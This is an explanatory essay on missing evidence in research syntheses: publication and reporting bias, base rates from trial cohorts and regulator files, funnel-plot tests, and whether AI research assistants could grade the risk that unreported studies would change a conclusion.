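# Should AI Research Assistants Grade the Risk That Missing Evidence Changes Their Conclusions?

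## What missing evidence is and what grading its risk would mean

AI research assistants are AI systems that search for studies and summarise or combine their findings to answer questions such as whether a treatment works. Some evidence is usually missing, because investigators leave some studies and results unreported and the assistant cannot access some other reports. If the missing studies would have supported the opposite conclusion, a clear summary with accurate citations can still give the wrong answer. One possible remedy is a missing-evidence grade, which is a rating, with reasons, of the risk that missing evidence would change the conclusion.

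### How studies become a conclusion

A study outcome is something investigators measure, such as pain on a 100-point scale after eight weeks of treatment. *ROB-ME* (Page, Sterne and colleagues, 2023) defines a study result as an estimate for that outcome together with a measure of its precision. In a trial, this might be the difference in average pain between the treated and untreated groups, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data). A study can measure an outcome and still publish no usable result for it.

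Evidence synthesis combines the findings of several studies to answer one question, with or without statistics. In a systematic review, the reviewers set criteria in advance for which studies to include, try to find every study that meets them, and describe their methods openly. Many systematic reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically averages the study results.

A simple average would treat a trial of forty people and a trial of four thousand alike, so meta-analyses give more weight to more precise studies. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the handbook of the health-review organisation Cochrane, describe a very common version:

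average effect = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) ÷ Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

Here Yᵢ is the effect estimate from study i, and SEᵢ is its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary by chance if investigators repeated the study. Halving the standard error quadruples the weight. Larger studies usually have smaller standard errors and so carry more weight, which means that how much a missing study distorts the average depends on its size as well as its result.

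Trial registration lets reviewers notice when evidence is missing. Investigators register a trial by entering its plan, including the outcomes they intend to measure, in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov, ideally before they enrol anyone. The entry then exists whatever the trial finds. Page, Sterne and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating and dealing with publication bias and other reporting biases in meta-analyses*, note that reviewers who restrict a meta-analysis to trials registered in advance can count how much evidence is missing, while reviewers who search for completed studies cannot. The restriction may reduce precision, since a question may have only a few small registered trials.

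### What AI research assistants do

The tools in use in late 2026 range from chatbots with search to automated systematic-review pipelines. Dementia Researcher's *Using AI for a Literature Review, Without Fake References* (2026), a guide for early-career scientists, warns that a general chatbot may write references from memory. It recommends search engines built on real databases, tools that answer only from papers the user supplies, and maps of how papers connect.

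Elicit is one of the more automated tools. The company said in May 2026 that its systematic-review product gathers up to 40,000 papers from PubMed (an index of biomedical articles), ClinicalTrials.gov and its own corpus of 138 million papers. It then screens them, extracts data and writes a report that draws on up to 200 of them. Park, Liu and colleagues (2026) built ClinicalTrialsHub, a search platform that combines the records of ClinicalTrials.gov with details that language models extract from PubMed articles. They report that it provides 83.8% more structured trial data than the register alone. Speed is a large part of these tools' appeal. *AI could speed up literature reviews from 'weeks to hours'* (Times Higher Education, December 2026) reported on a paper by Oxford and Imperial College academics who think AI could make literature reviews nearly 20 times faster, though still with human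 oversight.

Evaluation has concentrated on the steps after the search. The scoping review *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (2026) covered 222 articles, from searches that ended in early 2025. About 62% studied title and abstract screening, and 19% studied literature searching. Even perfect screening cannot recover studies that the search missed or that nobody published.

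### Four reasons why evidence may be absent

Page and colleagues illustrate non-reporting with an imagined trial comparing a glucocorticoid, an anti-inflammatory steroid, with placebo injections for shoulder pain. The investigators find that patients given the steroid have stronger shoulders than those given placebo, but no less pain and no better function.

Researchers might never publish a study because its findings conflict with what they expected, or because they assume that journal editors will not be interested. The usual names for this are publication bias and selective non-publication.

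They might instead publish the study without the result. Their article could describe the gain in strength and omit pain and function, or state only that pain scores were "not different between groups". A human reader can learn something from that phrase, but a meta-analysis cannot include the result without an estimate and a standard error. Methodologists call this outcome reporting bias or selective non-reporting of results.

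Both are forms of non-reporting bias, the distortion that arises when investigators decide whether to report results based on their P value, size or direction. (The P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.) In both cases, the meta-analysis of pain is missing a trial in which the injection did not help, so the average of the remaining trials tends to overstate the injection's benefit. If the whole trial stays unpublished, the meta-analysis of shoulder strength is also missing a favourable result and may understate that benefit. Reviewers therefore have to work out the direction of the bias separately for each outcome.

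The third kind of missing evidence is unretrieved evidence, which the investigators reported in full but the assistant did not find or could not open. The article may sit behind a paywall, be in a language the search did not cover, belong to a journal that the database does not index, or have been published after the assistant's last update. Ong, Merle and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis*, tried four "deep research" tools in early 2025 and found that they could not reach paywalled literature. They also expected such tools to favour English-language publications from Western countries. An assistant can also find a study but miss its result if it reads only the abstract. An older Elicit guide, *Analyze research papers at superhuman speed*, describes extracting information from the abstract when the full text was unavailable.

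Finally, the investigators may never have measured the outcome, perhaps because they had no instrument for measuring pain or because the study concerned only strength. In that case there is no hidden pain result to recover.

Whether missing evidence biases a synthesis depends on whether the results influenced what went missing. Deeks and colleagues, using statisticians' terms, call data "missing at random" when their absence is unrelated to their values. An analysis of the remaining data will then often be unbiased, though less precise. Data are "not missing at random" when their values influence whether they are missing, and an analysis of the available data will then typically be biased. Data withheld through selective non-publication or selective non-reporting are by definition not missing at random, while data on an outcome that nobody measured are normally missing at random.

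A reviewer often has to infer which description applies. Page and colleagues would suspect non-reporting if a trial gave favourable figures for deaths from one cause but none for deaths from all causes, which the investigators must also have recorded. They would not suspect it if funding ran out before the analysis or someone accidentally left an appendix off a website.

Unretrieved evidence is harder to classify. A paywall has no obvious link with what a study found, and if there is none, missing the paywalled studies mainly reduces precision. Other barriers are linked to results. Page and colleagues summarise research showing that studies with positive results tend to appear earlier and attract more citations than studies with null or negative ones. An assistant with an early cut-off date, or one that ranks papers by citations, could therefore collect a skewed sample even if every investigator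 eventually publishes. Language can also skew a sample, though the direction is unsettled. A 1997 comparison of German and English reports found that significant results more often went to English-language journals, while later comparisons found slightly smaller effects in the English-language trials.

These cases can look the same to the assistant. If a registered trial has no article attached, the trial may be unpublished, or the search may have missed its article. It helps to separate known missing results, whose studies have been identified, from suspected missing studies, which nobody has identified but which may exist and have gone unreported because of their results. A register entry often gives the planned number of participants, which lets a reviewer estimate how much weight a known missing result would have carried. The evidence for suspected missing studies is only indirect, such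 as small-study effects, the tendency of smaller studies to show larger effects. Unreported small trials can produce that pattern, but so can weaker methods in small trials or a real difference between their patients and those in large trials.

Measures of an assistant's search performance account for only some of the missing evidence. Elicit reports 95% recall, meaning that a single search found 95% of the studies included in 888 Cochrane reviews. The AI Search Evidence Wiki, a collection of findings on AI-assisted academic search, lists comparisons in which Elicit was less sensitive than completed review searches. Even perfect recall on a test like Elicit's would show only that the assistant had found what the reviewers found, because the calculation leaves out studies that the reviewers also missed.

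### Missing evidence, a biased estimate and a changed conclusion

People easily confuse three claims: that evidence is missing, that the estimate is biased, and that the conclusion would change. Each claim needs more support than the one before it.

Page and colleagues use an election as an analogy for missing evidence. An imaginary city votes narrowly to ban cheering at its football stadium, and journalists then discover that officials withheld the voting forms of 10% of the electorate, from an area overwhelmingly against the ban. A recount reverses the result because the race was close and the withheld votes leaned one way. If 70% of the counted votes had favoured the ban, it would still have passed with 63% of the total even if every withheld vote had gone against it, so the missing votes would have changed the margin but not the result.

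The same arithmetic applies to a meta-analysis. Suppose, with invented figures, that three trials of shoulder injections report pain reductions of 12, 16 and 20 points on the 100-point scale, with standard errors of 2, 4 and 4. The weights are 0.25, 0.0625 and 0.0625, and the weighted average is 14 points. Suppose also that patients and doctors had agreed beforehand that a reduction of less than 10 points is not worth an injection. Now suppose we add unreported trials that found no effect on pain.

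| Trials in the average | Average reduction in pain | 95% confidence interval | Average at least 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three reported trials | 14.0 | 10.8 to 17.2 | Yes |
| Plus one small null trial (standard error 4) | 12.0 | 9.0 to 15.0 | Yes |
| Plus three small null trials | 9.3 | 6.7 to 11.9 | No |
| Plus one large null trial (standard error 2) | 8.4 | 5.9 to 10.9 | No |

One small missing trial leaves the published average two points too high, but the injection still looks worthwhile. One large missing trial, or three small ones, would make its benefit look trivial. The original confidence interval gives no warning of this, although it lies wholly above 10 points, because it allows for chance variation in the trials that went into the average and not for the selective absence of others. (These figures assume one true effect common to all the trials. A random-effects meta-analysis,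 which lets the effect vary between trials, would spread the weights more evenly and give somewhat different numbers.)

A conclusion change is a shift across a threshold stated in advance, such as from a worthwhile effect to a trivial one, rather than any shift in the estimate. The threshold and the rule for applying it must be chosen first, because an assistant that picked either after seeing the numbers could make almost any synthesis look fragile or sturdy. For example, the single small trial would have changed the conclusion if the threshold had been 13 points, or if a stricter rule had required the whole confidence interval to lie above 10 points.

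Existing practice mostly goes no further than the middle claim. Reviewers who use ROB-ME, a structured tool for judging the risk of bias due to missing evidence, consider whether the omitted results would produce a "notable change" in the summary estimate. Such a change need not involve any decision threshold. But conclusions do sometimes change. Page and colleagues cite work by Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, who could make the same pain treatment appear effective or ineffective depending on whether they took the data from journal articles, conference abstracts, regulatory documents or individual participants' records.

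### What an assistant could tell the reader

There are at least five ways for an assistant to handle all this. In the shoulder example they would look roughly as follows.

- Silence: the assistant reports an average benefit of 14 points and does not mention absent trials.
- A general caveat: it adds that some relevant studies may be missing. This is true of nearly every synthesis, so it does not help a reader to tell a fragile conclusion from a sturdy one.
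- A statement of what the assistant searched: it lists the databases, queries and dates, and ideally the papers it found but could not open. Elicit already records its searches and exports them with the report. A reader can check such a statement, but has to work out the consequences alone.
- A sensitivity calculation: it repeats the analysis under different assumptions about the missing results and reports that three small null trials, or one large one, would bring the benefit below 10 points. A more elaborate version uses a selection model, a statistical model that estimates or assumes how the chance of being reported depends on a study's result.
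- A missing-evidence grade: it rates the risk as high, for example, and explains that the register lists a completed trial as large as the largest published one, that no pain result from it has appeared, and that a null result would reverse the conclusion.

An assistant could combine several of these, and a good grade would probably rest on a search statement and a sensitivity calculation. A sensitivity calculation shows how the conclusion would change if certain trials exist and found no effect. The grade goes further than either because it must also judge how likely that is, often with little to go on. Bayesian meta-analysis, which combines the data with a stated prior belief, is a partial model for this. Deeks and colleagues explain that it lets reviewers calculate the probability that an effect exceeds a chosen value, but they caution that the answer depends on the prior, so analysts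 can get different answers from the same data. Assumptions about unseen studies would have a similar influence on a missing-evidence grade.

A missing-evidence grade is also narrower than a rating of the certainty of evidence. Under a widely used system called GRADE, reviewers rate their confidence in an estimated effect as high, moderate, low or very low, and they consider other problems too, such as flaws in the trials and imprecise estimates. A conclusion could have low certainty because every trial was badly run, yet face little risk from missing evidence because every registered trial reported its results.

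To be informative, the grade should also be calibrated, meaning that the stated risks match how often conclusions change. Of the conclusions an assistant gives a 20% risk, about one in five should change once the missing results come to light. Verbal grades such as "low" and "high" can be tested this way only if someone first states what range of probabilities each word covers.

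## How much research goes unreported, and when it changes a conclusion

Nobody can count unreported studies by searching journals, so the best counts come from researchers who started with a list made before the results came in, such as an ethics committee's approvals, a funder's grants or a drug regulator's files. They then checked which of those studies had been made public. A few groups also added the missing results to meta-analyses to see what changed.

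### Trials that ethics committees approved

An ethics committee approves a trial before it begins, so its files include trials that later stopped early or went unreported. Kay Dickersin and colleagues used such files in 1992 to follow up applications to two review boards. A group based in Basel has since examined three sets of randomised trials from committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, adding British committees for the two later sets. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) covers trials approved in 2012. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) covers those approved in 2016. The researchers searched trial registers, PubMed, Google Scholar and Scopus for each trial, and contacted investigators when it was unclear what had happened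 to it.

| Year of approval | Trials | Follow-up | Results in a journal or register | No public results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2003 | 1,017 | About 12 years | 59% | 41% |
| 2012 | 326 | 10 years | 87% | 13% |
| 2016 | 347 | 8.5 years | 80% | 20% |

The apparent decline after 2012 is mostly due to shorter follow-up. After 8.5 years, 82% of the 2012 trials had public results, so reporting improved substantially after the early 2000s and then levelled off.

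Companies report their trials much more often than other sponsors do. In the 2016 set, 8% of industry-sponsored trials had no public results, compared with 34% of the others. Companies posted results in a register for 85% of their trials, while universities, hospitals and other non-industry sponsors did so for 10%.

An assistant could have noticed most of the gaps. Of the 71 trials from 2016 without public results, 53 had a register entry, which makes them known missing results. The other 18 had neither an entry nor an article, so only someone with access to the committee's files would know they existed. Another 27 trials had results in a register but no journal article. Those 27 would be unretrieved evidence for an assistant that searches only articles, although anyone can look them up.

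These cohorts show how many trials are missing but not whether their results were the reason. Some appear to be missing for other reasons. About 31% of the 2016 trials that stopped early had no public results, compared with 15% of the rest, and the most common reason for stopping was difficulty recruiting patients. All 12 trials that stopped for futility (because a useful result had become unlikely) reported their results, and all 12 had industry sponsors. The missing trials also tended to be small, with a median planned size of 120 participants, compared with 252 for those with results. Small trials carry less weight in a meta-analysis, so when a fifth of trials are missing, usually less than a fifth of the weight is missing.

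### Survey experiments with known results

To test whether results influence reporting, researchers need to know what the unpublished studies found. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) did this using studies from Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. Scholars propose experiments, such as varying the wording of a question, and reviewers accept fewer than one proposal in four. The programme also requires adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting an effect if there is one. Null results are therefore unlikely to be due to poor quality or tiny samples.

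Franco and colleagues analysed 221 of the 249 experiments that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers and emailed the researchers behind more than 100 studies for which they found none. Using the researchers' own descriptions, they classified results as strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if the tests supported few or none, and mixed otherwise. About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results.

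Most of this filtering happened before any editor saw a paper. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and among the studies they did write up, whether a study was published was not significantly related to its result. Of the 26 researchers who explained in detail why they hadn't written up their null results, 15 had given up because they thought a null result was unpublishable, nine had turned to other projects, and two had used smaller, less representative samples to publish papers supporting their original hypotheses. Franco and colleagues cite similar findings in medicine, including Dickersin's finding that studies went unpublished more because authors found null results uninteresting than because editors rejected them.

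Null results made up 22% of all the experiments. Combined with the percentages above, this implies that about a third of the unpublished experiments and under a tenth of the published ones had null results. Nearly a third of the unpublished experiments had strong results. An assistant that assumed every missing study had a null result would be too pessimistic, at least in this field.

The bias may also be shrinking. *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (Moniz, Druckman and Freese, 2025) examined later TESS projects and found that researchers still tended not to write up insignificant results, but the tendency was substantially smaller than in the previous decade.

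### Comparisons within the published literature

Most of psychology and political science has no list like the TESS archive, so researchers have looked for another unfiltered comparison. One candidate is the Registered Report, for which a journal reviews the question and methods before the study begins and commits to publishing whatever the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) summarises a 2021 comparison by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, in which 96% of 152 standard psychology papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of 71 Registered Reports.

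That gap of 52 percentage points probably overstates the number of suppressed null results. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt or for replications of disputed findings. Some of the gap may also come from researchers trying several analyses for a standard paper and reporting only the one that gave a positive result, which leaves a null result out of a published study. Still, the 96% figure is hard to explain without some selection of results, because even a well-designed study of a real effect often fails to reach statistical significance.

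Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) made a much larger count in political science in *It must be very hard to publish null results*. They used language models, checked against human experts, to classify the abstracts of 101,475 articles published since 2010 in 156 journals. Among articles that used statistical methods, fewer than 2% had abstracts reporting only null findings, while over 90% highlighted at least one significant result. They estimate that significant results are ten to a hundred times as likely as null results to be published.

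A simplified calculation shows where a range that wide comes from. Let q be the share of all completed studies with null results, and R the number of times likelier a significant result is to appear in print. If null results make up 2% of what appears, then

R = (98 ÷ 2) × q ÷ (1 − q)

R is about 12 if 20% of completed studies had null results, 49 if half did, and about 114 if 70% did. Nobody has observed this share, q, for political science as a whole, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how often researchers test real effects and how often their studies can detect them.

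Even the bottom of this range is well above the threefold difference in publication rates at TESS, but the two studies measure different things. Briggs and colleagues include null findings that are missing from abstracts for any reason, even if they are reported in the body of the paper, where an assistant that reads only abstracts would miss them. TESS projects are also expensive, carefully reviewed experiments, and Briggs and colleagues found that experiments and preregistered studies were somewhat more likely than other work to report null or mixed findings.

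These rates could change again as researchers write more with AI. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that among 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, the share containing no null statement rose after ChatGPT's release. The timing alone does not show that AI caused the rise.

### Antidepressants in the regulator's files

Drug regulators have an unusually complete record of trials. A company seeking approval in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the protocols before the trials begin. The company cannot hide an unfavorable trial from the agency, or replace the main outcome with a more favorable one without the agency noticing.

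In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared these files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and companies published 37 of those. The FDA considered the results of the other 36 negative or questionable. According to the narrative review *Reporting bias in medical research*, companies never published 22 of these, and most of the 14 they did publish conveyed a positive outcome. The journal articles made it appear that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%.

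The missing and altered results also inflated the estimated benefit. Turner's group measured it as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores. It was 0.41 in the journal articles and 0.31 in the FDA files. Both estimates favour the drugs over placebo, but a reader who had decided in advance that an effect below 0.35 didn't justify the side effects would reach opposite conclusions from the two.

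In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis for 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Companies published all 15 positive trials. Of the 15 negative ones, they published seven as negative, left six unpublished, and combined two in a single article that highlighted a positive result. The share of negative trials reported faithfully had risen from 11% to 47%, and the inflation had halved, with an effect of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA files. The inflation disappeared when Turner and colleagues kept only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But that restriction also removes much of the unfavourable evidence, because the FDA approves the doses that did well in trials.

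Nearly all the remaining bias came from two of the four drugs. For one of them, vilazodone, the FDA files contained seven trials, five of them negative, but the journals contained only the two positive ones. The estimated effect was 0.28 from the journals and 0.16 from the FDA files. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for the five missing trials or for the sixth unpublished trial, which tested desvenlafaxine. An assistant that looked for gaps by matching registry entries to articles could easily have missed all six.

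The number of missing trials is also a poor guide to how much the results are distorted. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* breaks down the 2008 data by drug. Every fluoxetine trial had published results, yet the drug's estimated effect was 10% lower in the FDA data, presumably because some articles reported results selectively. Bupropion had the largest share of unpublished trials, at 67%, but the estimated effect fell most for mirtazapine (39%) and nefazodone (41%). Reviewers check funnel plots for asymmetry, which can suggest missing studies, but the plots showed none for any of the 12 drugs.

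Antidepressants may be an extreme case. Turner's group found reporting bias in trials of drugs for schizophrenia and anxiety too, but less of it. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012) reports an average effect size of 0.47 for the published schizophrenia trials and 0.23 for the unpublished ones.

### What happened when researchers added the missing results

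Hart, Lundh and Bero (2012), in *Effect of reporting bias on meta-analyses of drug trials*, asked whether the antidepressant findings held for other drugs. For drugs the FDA approved in 2001 and 2002, they identified trial results in the agency's files that no journal had published. They found suitable systematic reviews for nine of the drugs and recalculated 42 meta-analyses from those reviews with and without the unpublished results, following the original reviewers' methods.

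The researchers expected the drugs to look worse, but of the 41 meta-analyses of benefit, 19 showed a smaller benefit, 19 showed a larger one, and three did not change. The median decrease was 11% and the median increase was 13%, but some shifts were much larger. The antipsychotic aripiprazole looked 53% less effective on one psychiatric rating scale and 166% more effective on another. The only meta-analysis of harm showed more harm.

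Few of these shifts changed whether a result was statistically significant. All 34 results that had favoured the drug still did so, and four of the seven non-significant results became significant in the drug's favour. But significance is a crude test of whether a conclusion changed. The original estimate for the migraine drug eletriptan was that patients who took it were 7.9 times as likely as the comparison group to be free of pain after an hour, and the recalculated estimate was 4.7 times. Both estimates are significant, but the difference might matter to someone choosing between eletriptan and a cheaper drug.

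The sample probably understates how often missing evidence overturns a conclusion. It contains only FDA-approved drugs, and approval requires convincing trial evidence, so most of these drugs did work. Missing evidence is more likely to overturn a conclusion when the treatment's true effect is close to zero.

In *Systematic review finds that study data not published in full text articles*, Schmucker, Blümle and colleagues (2017) gathered seven projects of this kind, covering 187 meta-analyses. The seven include the work by Hart and colleagues, as well as projects led by Egger, McAuley and Golder that counted changes in significance. Some of these concern grey literature, meaning reports from outside commercial and academic publishing, such as conference abstracts and dissertations.

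| Project | Data added or removed | Meta-analyses | Changes in statistical significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart, 2012 | Unpublished FDA results on benefit | 41 | 4 |
| Egger, 2003 | Grey literature and unpublished trials | 60 | 4 |
| McAuley, 2000 | Grey literature | 41 | 3 |
| Golder, 2016 | Unpublished data on harms | 20 | 4 |

Together that makes 15 changes in 162 meta-analyses, or about 9%. In at least ten of the 15, the fuller data made a non-significant result significant, often because the estimate became more precise. Only a minority were the kind people usually worry about, where an apparent effect disappears once the missing trials are included.

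This 9% is a rough figure. In the projects led by Egger and McAuley, the original reviewers had already found the grey literature, so those rows measure the effect of evidence that is hard to find. Evidence that somebody is withholding could matter more. Missing evidence may also affect findings on harms differently from findings on benefits. Golder and colleagues (2016) found strong evidence that much of the information on adverse events remains unpublished, and that unpublished versions of a study contain more adverse events than the published versions. They also warn that researchers may be more likely to publish such comparisons when the differences are large, which would mean that the literature on missing evidence is itself affected by selective publication.

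Outcomes missing from published trials may distort conclusions more than these counts suggest. Hart and colleagues describe an earlier study, ORBIT, that examined selective reporting of outcomes in the trials behind Cochrane reviews. Adjusting for the suspected omissions reduced the estimated effect by at least 20% in about a quarter of the meta-analyses. Eight of 42 statistically significant results were no longer significant after the adjustment. These figures come from a sensitivity analysis, not recovered data, so they show how the omissions could have affected the results.

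The antidepressant reboxetine, which several European countries had approved, shows how far unpublished data can move a conclusion. In 2010 Eyding and colleagues at IQWiG, the German institute that assesses treatments, obtained the manufacturer's unpublished data and found that data on about three-quarters of the patients in the relevant trials was missing from journals. The published trials had overstated the drug's benefit over placebo by up to 115%. With all the data included, patients on reboxetine were not significantly more likely to recover than those on placebo, and they did worse than patients on the main alternative drugs.

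The second case is oseltamivir, the influenza drug sold as Tamiflu, which governments stockpiled partly in the hope that it would prevent serious complications. An early Cochrane review accepted that it did, based on a company-funded analysis of ten trials, most of which had never been published in full. Cochrane reviewers later obtained the clinical study reports, the long documents that companies prepare for regulators. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day, but found no reliable evidence that it reduced hospital admissions or serious complications. The missing data left the conclusion about symptoms largely intact but undermined the conclusion about complications, which had helped justify the stockpiles.

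Both cases became famous because the conclusions changed, so they say little about how often this happens.

### From base rates to a single question

An assistant could start from these figures and adjust them for field, sponsor and date. For example, if a trial has no article 8.5 years after approval, the assistant should be more inclined to check the register for results when the sponsor is a company than when it is a university. It should also be more suspicious of a uniformly positive set of antidepressant trials from the 1990s than of one from the 2010s.

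This starting point is still a poor estimate of the risk for a particular conclusion. Schmucker and colleagues doubt that a reviewer can judge in advance whether adding unpublished data will alter a conclusion. Hart and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the direction or size of the effect, and that reviewers must measure it for each drug and outcome.

That seems too pessimistic about predicting the size of the change. In Hart's own data, the median change was 19% when unpublished results made up more than half of the evidence, and 7% when they made up less. A reviewer who knew that data from three-quarters of the reboxetine patients were missing would have had good reason to call the risk high before seeing any unpublished results. The direction of the change is harder to predict, as the even split in Hart's meta-analyses shows.

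An assistant that gave every synthesis a 9% risk might be well calibrated across a collection like Schmucker's, but its grades would not help readers tell a conclusion like the one about reboxetine from one that would hold up once the missing evidence was included. The recovered regulator data offer a rare way to test whether an AI system can make that distinction, because they show whether a conclusion changes when missing results are added.

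## Statistical tests for missing studies and the funnel plot dispute

For most research questions, reviewers have no regulator's files to check, so they look for signs of missing studies in the studies they have. The usual sign is that small studies show larger effects than large ones. Statisticians have argued since the 1990s about what this pattern means, and it is weaker evidence of missing studies than many reviewers suppose. For grading, it is more useful to calculate how selective publication would have to be to change the conclusion.

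### Funnel plots and Egger's regression

A funnel plot is a scatter plot with one point for each study. Sterne, Sutton and colleagues (2011), in *Recommendations for examining and interpreting funnel plot asymmetry in meta-analyses*, describe the usual layout, with the effect estimate on the horizontal axis and the standard error on an inverted vertical axis, so that the largest studies sit at the top. The results of small studies vary more by chance, so the points should spread out towards the bottom like an upturned funnel. Reviewers often add a triangle that extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average. About 95% of the points should fall inside it if every study estimates the same effect and there is no bias.

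Selective publication can remove one of the lower corners of a funnel plot. Suppose that a shoulder injection truly reduces pain by 5 points, and that researchers publish a trial only if it shows a statistically significant benefit. Because estimates vary by chance around the true effect, about 71% of large trials with a standard error of 2 would reach the 3.9 points needed for significance, but only about 24% of small trials with a standard error of 4 would reach the 7.8 points they need. The published large trials would then average about 6 points and the published small ones about 10. On the plot, the small trials would sit further to the right, with a gap at the lower left where the unpublished ones would have been.

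Egger, Davey Smith and colleagues (1997), in *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, replaced the visual judgement with a regression. They divide each estimate by its standard error (SE) and fit a straight line:

estimate ÷ SE = a + b × (1 ÷ SE)

Multiplying both sides by the standard error makes the line easier to interpret:

estimate = b + a × SE

The slope, a, is how much the estimate grows for each extra unit of standard error, and it should be close to zero if small and large studies find similar effects. The constant, b, is the effect the line predicts for an infinitely large study, whose standard error would be zero. Egger and colleagues treat a P value below 0.1 for the slope as evidence of asymmetry. They chose a looser threshold than the usual 0.05 because most meta-analyses contain few trials.

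The three invented shoulder trials from the first section reported reductions of 12, 16 and 20 points, with standard errors of 2, 4 and 4. For these trials, a is 3 and b is 6. The slope is steep, but its P value is about 0.25 because three trials are too few to establish a line. A reviewer would report no significant asymmetry, even though the line predicts a 6-point reduction in a very large trial, well short of the 10 points that patients and doctors wanted.

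To check whether asymmetry predicts disagreement with later large trials, Egger and colleagues found eight meta-analyses that could each be compared with one. Four agreed with the large trial, meaning that the effects pointed the same way and the estimates were within 30% of each other. The other four had shown more benefit than the large trial. Three of those four had asymmetrical funnel plots, and none of the four that agreed did. The fourth, on aspirin for preventing pre-eclampsia, had only six trials, and its plot became asymmetrical when the researchers added nine more. Asymmetry predicted disagreement well, but there were only eight pairs, and a large trial can also contradict a meta-analysis for reasons unrelated to unpublished studies.

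### Other causes of asymmetry

One of the four discordant pairs concerned specialist consultations for elderly hospital patients. Egger and colleagues suggested that staff might have delivered the service less thoroughly in the large trial, which would make its smaller effect genuine. In a letter also titled *Bias in meta-analysis detected by a simple, graphical test*, Stuck, Rubenstein and Wieland (1998), specialists in geriatric medicine, argued that the asymmetry was probably due to true heterogeneity, meaning real differences in effect between studies.

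Small trials may make a funnel plot lopsided because they recruit patients at higher risk, who have more to gain. Sterne and colleagues also list weaker methods as a cause, along with chance, which can produce a lopsided plot when there are few studies.

A funnel plot can be asymmetric even if no study is missing, because of how some standard errors are calculated. The standard error of an odds ratio (a comparison of the odds of an event in two groups) depends partly on the odds ratio itself, so the two can be correlated. Standardised mean differences, the measure used in the antidepressant studies, have the same problem. *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments* showed with simulated and real data that Egger's regression and another common method signal bias too often when applied to this measure.

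Contour-enhanced funnel plots can help to separate the explanations for a gap in the plot. Reviewers add lines marking where a result would have a P value of 0.1, 0.05 or 0.01. If the gap lies where results would be non-significant, selective reporting is a plausible cause. If it lies where results would be significant and in the direction the researchers wanted, something else is probably responsible, since few people hide such results.

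Trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack show what a reviewer can and can't infer from an asymmetrical funnel plot. A meta-analysis of small trials found that magnesium reduced deaths, but a very large trial, ISIS-4, then found no benefit. The funnel plot of all the trials is clearly asymmetrical. However, many of the favourable small trials were not statistically significant, so Sterne and colleagues conclude that publication bias can't fully explain the pattern. They think flaws in the small trials or improvements in standard care, such as the spread of aspirin, are plausible explanations. Egger and colleagues had reported in 1997 that the trial data did not support the explanation based on standard care. An assistant that noticed the asymmetry would have been right to distrust the benefit, but it could not have established that missing trials caused the asymmetry.

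The conclusion in this case also depended on the choice of average. ISIS-4 had 90% of the weight in a fixed-effect analysis, which showed no benefit. A random-effects analysis spreads the weights more evenly, so the small trials dominated and magnesium appeared to save lives. Sterne and colleagues advise reviewers worried about asymmetry to compare the two averages when the studies' results differ by more than chance. An assistant could make this comparison whenever it has the estimates and standard errors.

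Defenders of Egger's test can fairly reply that asymmetry matters whatever its cause. Egger and colleagues argue that asymmetry always means the combined estimate is biased, unless it arose by chance. This is a good reason to lower confidence in the estimate, but a missing-evidence grade concerns only one possible cause of asymmetry. If the small trials were badly run, finding every unpublished trial would not correct their flaws.

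### Small meta-analyses and misread plots

As a rule of thumb, Sterne and colleagues recommend against testing for asymmetry when a meta-analysis has fewer than ten studies. With so few, the tests will often miss a real difference between small and large studies, and a larger share of the significant results will be false alarms. The rule excludes most medical meta-analyses. *Examining and Interpreting Doi Plot Asymmetry in Meta-Analyses of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Furuya-Kanamori, Rousou and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 47,481 Cochrane meta-analyses with at least three studies, in which the median number of studies was five.

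Ten studies may be too few. Lau, Ioannidis and colleagues (2006) write in *The case of the misleading funnel plot* that 30 or more are usually needed, and that even 60 can be too few for a moderate treatment effect. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) calls detection "practically impossible" with fewer than 100 studies. It cites simulations in which some methods worked when every non-significant result was missing, but lost much of their power once as few as 10% of those results were present. That claim seems too strong for studies that all estimate the same effect, where Egger's test can detect strong selection with 20 studies or fewer. It is more reasonable for the mixed collections of studies common in psychology.

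*Effect Sizes, Power, and Biases in Intelligence Research* examined 130 meta-analyses in that field and found a clear overall tendency for smaller studies to report larger effects. Only 17 of the meta-analyses (13%) showed a significant tendency when tested individually. Some of the others may have had no such tendency, but the tests had little power to detect one in the smaller meta-analyses.

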